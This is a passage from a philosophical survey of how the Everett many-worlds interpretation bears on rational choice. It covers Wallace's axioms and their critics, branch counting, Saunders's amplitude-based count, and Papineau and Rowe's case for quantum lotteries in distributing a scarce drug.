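Finkelstein's argument about descendants is more serious. Suppose the Egalitarian has two successors, each of whom has a successor. The Egalitarian wants these "grandchildren" to fare equally, but each successor cares only about their own line. Finkelstein sees nothing irrational in caring about something that none of one's successors care about. He points out that followers of the Born rule do this too, since they care about the weights of the branches they are about to create, while a person who lives in one of these branches usually doesn't know its weight.

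This comparison is not convincing, because the Egalitarian can disagree with her successors about what they should do, whereas followers of the Born rule never do. Finkelstein also makes the better point that Wallace's argument is about widespread conflict, while his axiom excludes even occasional conflict. Agents may branch trillions of times a second, but they make far fewer decisions, and few of those raise questions of fairness. An agent could therefore care about fairness and still cooperate with her later selves nearly all the time.

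Kent goes further and argues that real people routinely violate diachronic consistency. Their values change as they get older, partly because of their own decisions and in ways they can't predict. He thinks we can say at most that the axiom often holds approximately in the short term, which isn't enough for the proof. Wallace could answer that he is describing ideal agents, and that unplanned changes of mind don't justify planned ones.

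Kent admits that violations can look bad. One of his alternatives to the Born rule ranks acts by a chosen percentile of their results, such as the level that successors with 5 per cent of the weight fall below. Suppose someone offers an agent who ranks acts this way money to stand in a radiation field where the weight of death is 1 in 10,000 per second. She will accept for one second, because death has far less than 5 per cent of the weight, and she will accept again every second. But she would refuse to commit to an hour, because the weight of death over an hour is about 30 per cent.

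An agent whom Kent calls the Price-Rawlsian avoids this problem. The name refers to Price and to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the worst off. This agent ranks acts by the fate of the worst-off successor, and refuses the offer for any length of time unless the risk is zero. It never prefers a plan that all its later selves reject, because if one plan's worst result is at least as good as another's for every later self, it is at least as good overall. But the agent can be indifferent when some later selves are not. In the seven-branch case, for example, the worst result is $1,000 either way. This indifference violates Wallace's axiom, but it is not a conflict of interest and doesn't threaten agency. The main problem for this agent is still that nearly every act may have some terrible branch.

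Finkelstein's Optimist ranks acts by the best-off successor instead. Suppose one successor can choose between $2 and $1, while another gets $3 either way. The first successor prefers $2, but the Optimist is indifferent, and so violates diachronic consistency. The Optimist also violates continuity. Given a choice between $1 for certain and $1 with weight ε, the Optimist prefers the certain dollar if ε is zero, but is indifferent if ε is positive, however small.

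Finkelstein suggests that the Optimist might follow Saunders in expecting to become one of the successors, and trust to luck about which one. This might be callous towards the others, he says, but callousness isn't irrational. But someone who always expects the best result would seem unreasonable in a single world as well. In another version, the Optimist is so frail that any disappointment is fatal, so all the survivors are in the best branch. This version is more plausible because it depends on caring only about survivors, rather than on believing in one's own luck.

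### Can what happens in one branch matter in another?

Mandolesi separates two ideas in diachronic consistency. The first is that preferences should stay the same over time, which he says already follows from state supervenience. If an act produces only one branch, the agent should rank the possible continuations the same way before and after it, because they lead to the same final states. The second, which he calls Branch Independence, is that when two plans differ only in some branches, the agent should consider only those branches when choosing between them. Mandolesi finds no argument for this in Wallace.

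He illustrates the problem with three bets on measurements whose two results have equal weight. Bet A pays $1,000 on "up" and costs $100 on "down". Bet B pays $1,000 on "up" and nothing on "down". Bet C is the same as B, except that the successor who gets nothing goes on to play A. If the agent would rather play A than do nothing, diachronic consistency requires her to prefer C to B. But B leaves her successors with $1,000 or nothing, and C leaves them with $1,000 or a loss of $100. C is better only if it matters that the total weight of the $1,000 branches is 3/4 rather than 1/2. Mandolesi argues that she need not believe this before she accepts the Born rule.

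Branch Independence resembles a principle of Savage's that is already controversial in ordinary decision theory. The usual defence is that if a coin lands tails, what would have happened on heads never happens, so it shouldn't affect what one does next. That defence is not available under branching, because both results happen.

The argument from agency does not obviously support Branch Independence either. In Price's reincarnation example, the later self may still care about the whole group. If the six lucky successors do the same, they will turn down the extra $100 and will not conflict with the original agent. Wallace's formalism excludes such people because it makes a later self's preferences depend only on the state of its own branch.

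Wallace's best answer may be that nobody could consistently pursue fairness among all the branches that have split from their own, because they would have to keep track of an enormous number of people they can't observe. If they considered only their future branches, the conflicts with their earlier selves would return. This makes complete fairness between branches impractical, but it doesn't make it irrational to want equal shares in a particular choice. As Kent observes, parents have many aims that they can't calculate exactly, such as dividing an estate equally or according to need, and nobody seriously thinks that only one of these aims is rational.

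Mandolesi also finds a tension between two of Wallace's assumptions about physics. Branches stay separate because the environment keeps records of how they differ, but the proof assumes that agents can erase every trace of a result, including the traces in the environment. This objection is independent of Price's because it doesn't depend on whether anyone cares about fairness.

### Can anyone justify the axioms without probability?

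The philosophers Emily Adlam and Jacob Barandes argue in *Against Many Worlds* (2026) that any derivation of this type has a problem. They imagine being told to be rational in some specific way and asking why. The usual answer is that it makes success more probable, but Everettians who are still trying to derive probability can't say this. They also can't point to the failures of people who ignored the advice, since in some branches people ignore it and do very well. Adlam and Barandes call such people "Costanza agents", after a character in the sitcom *Seinfeld* who prospers by doing the opposite of what seems sensible.

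They make a similar objection to Dutch-book arguments, which try to show that an agent is irrational by finding bets she would accept that together are certain to lose her money. Under branching, the loss is not certain, because in some strange branches the other party never collects. Ignoring these branches because they are improbable would be circular.

This is a strong objection to the claim that agents do better by following the axioms. It is weaker against Wallace's main defence of diachronic consistency, which is that people in constant conflict with their later selves can't act at all. This defence is about what it takes to be an agent, and doesn't depend on how often agents succeed. But if Finkelstein is right that agency can survive occasional conflicts, Wallace needs some other reason to forbid them. He can't say that agents who tolerate such conflicts will probably do worse, because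 he has not yet derived any probabilities.

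## Can it be rational to care about the number, variety or fair spread of branches?

Under Wallace's axiom of branching indifference, a rational agent does not care about extra branching that changes no one's reward, but many people who come across the Everett interpretation do care about it. If every branch is real and nobody inside a branch can detect its weight, two branches that each contain a happy successor seem better than one.

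### Counting branches

Branch counting gives each of N branches the probability 1/N. Wallace thinks the physicist Neil Graham may have been the first to propose it, in 1973, and objects to it with an example. An agent measures a spin and receives a reward of utility r if the result is "up". One of the two branches contains the reward, so a branch counter values the bet at r/2. If the winner then makes a second measurement, with two possible results that don't affect the reward, two of the three branches contain the reward and the branch counter values the bet at 2r/3. A branch counter could therefore improve any bet by having the winners make pointless measurements afterwards.

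A determined branch counter might accept this result, so the example depends on branching indifference. Wallace argues that branching goes on constantly and nobody can control it, so nobody could act on a preference about it. He also argues that there is no definite number of branches to care about. He is stricter here than about continuity, because he thinks no strategy even approximates caring about the number of branches.

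Dizadji-Bahmani's *In Defence of Branch Counting in an Everettian Multiverse* argues that agents should count branches because each is equally real. He distinguishes the claim that there is no fact about how many branches there are from the claim that nobody can find out the number, and holds that neither is justified. The distinction matters because an agent could still estimate a number that exists but is hard to discover.

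Khawaja, in *Conquering Mount Everett*, grants that the number of branches is vague but argues that agents can still use branch counting. If the laws of physics fixed the chance of an event only to within a range, people could still use chances by making their confidence equally imprecise. In the same way, if "up" occurs in between 40 and 60 per cent of branches, depending on the scale of description, an agent's confidence in "up" could cover that range. This seems right, but a very wide range would be almost no help to the agent in deciding what to do.

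### Repairing the rule

Dividing the probability equally at each measurement and never revising it avoids Wallace's example but violates state supervenience. The first measurement gives "up" and "down" one half each, and the second splits the "up" half into two quarters, so the bet is still worth r/2. Under this rule, game C from Wallace's proof, in which the winner's branch splits again, is worth r/2, while game D, which produces its three branches in one step, is worth 2r/3. Erasure can make their final states identical, so the rule can give the same state two different values.

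Khawaja proposes instead to count the branches that exist when the agent sees the result. If she looks straight away, there are two, and later branching makes no difference. If she keeps her eyes closed until after the second measurement, there are three, and her confidence in "up" should be 2/3. Khawaja accepts this and compares it to the Sleeping Beauty problem, where many philosophers think confidence in the result of a coin toss should depend on how often someone will wake up after each result. But then someone who has bet on "up" can make the bet look better by keeping her eyes closed while the winner makes pointless measurements, which is close to the behaviour Wallace objected to.

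The main argument for this rule is about accuracy. Suppose m of n branches have the result "up", and all the successors have confidence δ in "up". Give each successor a penalty equal to the square of the distance between δ and the truth, which is 1 in the "up" branches and 0 in the others. The total penalty is

m(1 − δ)² + (n − m)δ²,

which is smallest when δ = m/n, the share of branches with "up". However, if one multiplies each penalty by the weight of its branch, the same calculation gives the total weight of the "up" branches, which is the Born rule. The calculation therefore can't settle whether successors should count equally.

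Khawaja recognises this and gives a separate argument for equality. Brains work the same way in every branch, so pain in a low-weight branch is no duller than pain elsewhere. If it were, people could notice branching by how things felt. The argument strengthens Price's complaint that low weight is no reason to care less about someone, but it doesn't help determine how many people there are to care about.

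### A count that agrees with the Born rule

In *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, Saunders (2021) rejects the traditional count for a different reason. Suppose an experimenter prepares a particle closer and closer to a pure "up" state. As long as any amplitude for "down" remains, the number of "down" branches depends on how the apparatus responds to "down", not on the size of the amplitude. The share of "down" branches therefore stays the same as the preparation improves, and falls to zero only if the preparation is perfect, which nobody can achieve. He argues that a count unaffected by nearly everything about the quantum state is not an interpretation of that state.

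Saunders proposes dividing the state into pieces of equal amplitude and counting those. An outcome of weight 2/3 then contains twice as many pieces as one of weight 1/3. Using smaller pieces increases their number, but the ratio stays the same apart from rounding. Saunders takes the method from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who in 1877 counted the possible states of a gas by dividing them into cells of equal volume.

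The ratios agree with the Born rule, so an agent who cares about the number of branches in this sense makes the same choices as Wallace's agents. Saunders can also accept a version of branching indifference, in which the agent should not care how the pieces are grouped into noticeably different branches as long as everyone's reward stays the same.

Khawaja objects that these pieces are not branches, because splitting the state by amplitude does not consistently account for whether the pieces interfere. Khawaja also sees no reason why a rule for setting one's confidence must vary smoothly with the state, even if the laws of motion do.

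Saunders concedes that treating the pieces as equally probable needs some justification, and he cites Deutsch's symmetry argument for it. His count therefore does not independently support the Born rule. But if it is an acceptable way to count, someone can care about the number of branches without disagreeing with the rule.

### Outcomes without numbers

Price accepts that branch counting fails, but he thinks a different kind of equality survives. He calls this view outcome egalitarianism. Every outcome of non-zero weight has the same kind of claim to be considered, and the outcomes are not compared numerically. Someone deciding about the operation at Bondi would consider the successor with two legs and the successor with none, without asking how many of each there are. This view requires only that each outcome happens to someone, which Wallace also believes.

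But almost every outcome happens to someone, whatever the agent does. An agent whom Finkelstein calls the Stoic always expects the best outcome that can happen, even if its weight is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A bookmaker offers the Stoic a choice between a game that pays $1 however a coin lands and a game that pays nothing however it lands. The Stoic would rather have a dollar than not, but even if the Stoic chooses the second game, the bookmaker's money ends up in the Stoic's pocket by quantum tunnelling in some branch of minuscule weight. So the Stoic has no preference between these games, or between any others.

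The Stoic, an agent who is indifferent between all acts, satisfies Wallace's 2009 axioms and is excluded only by Mandolesi's extra axiom. Finkelstein objects in advance to repairs of this type, arguing that they would be added to save the proof and not because rationality requires them. Whether or not the extra axiom is justified, the Stoic has no basis for choosing one act over another.

Unlike a Stoic, an outcome egalitarian considers bad outcomes as well as the best one, but she has a similar problem. If every act leads to every outcome, and weights don't matter, then every act gives rise to the same claims. Price makes a similar point in a footnote, where he says that anyone who decides to do something will have some descendants who do it and some who don't, so it is hard to see what an effective choice would be. He presents this as a problem for the Everett interpretation in general,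 but it seems worse for outcome egalitarians, because followers of the Born rule can at least say that a decision changes the weights. To get any advice from her view, an outcome egalitarian probably has to ignore outcomes with small enough weights, which means that weight matters to some extent.

### Does branching make the future more important?

If branching multiplies people, it might also multiply happiness and suffering. The forum post *Ethics in Many Worlds* explores this with a toy model in which the number of worlds grows tenfold each day. Someone can have a five-hour spa session today or a two-hour session in ten days. In ten days there will be ten billion copies of the person, who will enjoy 20 billion hours between them. For anyone who wants the greatest total welfare, later benefits and harms would therefore matter enormously more than earlier ones. This doesn't follow for someone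 who cares about average welfare, because copying everyone leaves the average the same.

The model has an odd consequence that the post doesn't mention. Waiting an eleventh day would multiply the benefit by ten again, and so would each day after that. If the offer stayed open, the person would always have a reason to postpone the session and would never go.

The post acknowledges that the argument may depend on counting branches. Branching divides the total weight without increasing it. If welfare counts in proportion to weight, an hour at the spa is worth the same on either day, so the five-hour session is better. Saunders's count gives the same result if pieces of the same size are used on both days.

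Vagueness alone doesn't defeat the argument, though. If there are more branches tomorrow at every reasonable scale of description, the number has grown, even if nobody can say by how much. Someone who shares Khawaja's view that pain is equally bad in every branch, and who also wants to minimise total pain, has some reason to accept the conclusion. Khawaja's own rule doesn't lead to it, because the rule uses only the share of branches with each result, not the total number of branches.

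Another reply is that the people who will diverge tomorrow already exist today as overlapping histories, so branching separates people without adding any. This fits Saunders's suggestion that a person is a whole history. *Ethics in Many Worlds* answers with the example of a conscious computer. If every wire is split lengthwise, the result is two computers running the same program. It seems strange to say that the original machine contained two minds just because someone could later divide it. The comparison is suggestive, but part of the dispute is whether branching is like splitting wires.

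### One branch of each

An agent might care about variety among her branches, however many there are. In a 2004 seminar, Adam Elga described a student who prefers physics to history but likes both. She would rather study physics in half of her branches and history in the other half than study physics in all of them.

Expected utility theory does not allow someone to prefer a split between physics and history to having either one in every branch. If physics has utility 10 and history 8, an even split has expected utility 9, which is less than physics everywhere. The same is true for any other utilities and weights, because a weighted average of two utilities can never be higher than both.

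Wallace considers the successor who ends up in history. She could switch to physics without harming her counterpart. If she wants to switch, she disagrees with her earlier self, which violates diachronic consistency. If she doesn't, she values history chosen by this process more than physics chosen against it, so history chosen this way should count as a different reward from plain history. If that reward has a utility of 11, for example, the even split is worth 10.5, and the student can follow the Born rule after all. Wallace points out that the same thing happens without branching, when a student prefers physics but finds it comforting to let a coin decide.

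The comparison with the coin is inexact, because the second student is comforted by something that happened in her own past, while Elga's student wants another version of herself to be studying physics, which is a fact about a different branch. Her preference also creates a difficulty for Wallace's proof, which assumes that the agent can give any reward to all of her successors. He needs this assumption to measure utilities, because he compares a reward received in every branch with a bet. But no act could give all of her successors "history while another successor studies physics". Wallace admits that decision theory could not get started if the value of every reward depended on how it came about, though he adds that this is equally true in a single world.

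Someone who wants variety could let a quantum device make her difficult decisions. Literary Hub's *If You Existed in Multiple Universes* mentions this as a way to ensure that the best option is chosen in at least one branch, although it says branching makes little difference to how people should live. But if a single branch is enough, the device is probably unnecessary. A student who firmly decides on physics will still have some successors of tiny weight who study history. The device matters only to someone who wants each option to have a substantial weight.

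### One dose and two patients

Papineau and Rowe (2023), in *The MWI and Distributive Justice*, argue that believers in many worlds should sometimes use quantum lotteries for the sake of fairness. In their example, a disease causes Ann 6 units of pain a week and Bill 4. Each week there is one dose of a drug, which can relieve only one of them.

If the disease lasts a year, giving Ann every dose relieves 52 × 6 = 312 units. Giving her 60 per cent of the doses and Bill the rest relieves 270.4 units, but seems fairer. Papineau and Rowe suppose for illustration that the extra fairness is worth 100 units, which makes sharing better by 58.4 units.

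Now suppose that the disease lasts one week and there is a single dose. A lottery that gives Ann a 60 per cent chance and Bill 40 per cent has an expected relief of

0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2,

compared with 6 if Ann simply gets the drug. Some philosophers think that fairness can justify the lottery even so. Papineau and Rowe disagree, as far as a single world is concerned. A chance of relief does Bill no good if he loses, just as a 90 per cent chance of winning a bet is worth nothing to someone whose horse fails to come in. And if Bill wins, Ann can complain that the drug should have gone to the person who needed it more. They accept that a lottery can help when two people have equal claims, because it prevents favouritism, but here there is a good reason to choose Ann.

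Under branching, a quantum lottery gives the drug to a real successor of Ann in one branch and a real successor of Bill in the other. Papineau and Rowe conclude that the lottery shares out actual relief, as the weekly doses did, and that its fairness can make up for the loss of 0.8 units. They don't say it always will, since this depends on the strength of Ann's and Bill's claims to the drug and the details of the lottery.

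Their argument sounds like Price's, but they agree with Wallace, against Price, that someone who worries about unlucky successors can adjust her utilities and keep the Born rule. Their argument also depends on the branches' weights. If all that matters is that Bill gets the drug in some real branch, he will get it in one of tiny weight even when the doctor decides to give it to Ann. And a 99/1 lottery would give each patient a successor with the drug, just as the 60/40 lottery does. Their lottery is fairer only if a branch's weight measures how large a share of the drug it represents, which an outcome egalitarian denies.

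### What if Bill wins?

Wallace's reply about variety raises a problem for Papineau and Rowe, though they do not apply it to their own example. In the branch where Bill has won, the doctor still has the dose and could give it to Ann instead, relieving 6 units of pain rather than 4. If she considers only her own branch, she will do so. Ann then gets the drug in both branches, so the lottery has achieved nothing.

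Following Wallace, one can say that "Bill gets the dose he won" is a different reward from "Bill gets a dose", and that it has an extra value b. The doctor will keep to the result if 4 + b is more than 6, so b must be more than 2. Before the draw, the lottery is worth

0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (4 + b) = 5.2 + 0.4b,

which is more than 6 under exactly the same condition. The doctor and her later self now agree, and she is following the Born rule.

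The source of the extra value is harder to identify. If it comes from keeping to the result of a fair draw, a doctor in a single world could value that just as much, so branching would not make the lottery worthwhile. Papineau and Rowe have to say that it comes from Ann actually getting the drug in the other branch. But then the reward no longer lies within one branch, and no act could provide it in every branch, because Bill can't get the drug in all of them if Ann gets it in one.

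Papineau and Rowe could give up the requirement that rewards lie within branches. The doctor would use the weights to calculate the average relief and each patient's share, and would then add some value for fairness. This looks like a coherent way to choose, but it is a global preference of the kind Price defends, so it is difficult to reconcile with fully agreeing with Wallace. They do say that their argument doesn't depend on Wallace being right.
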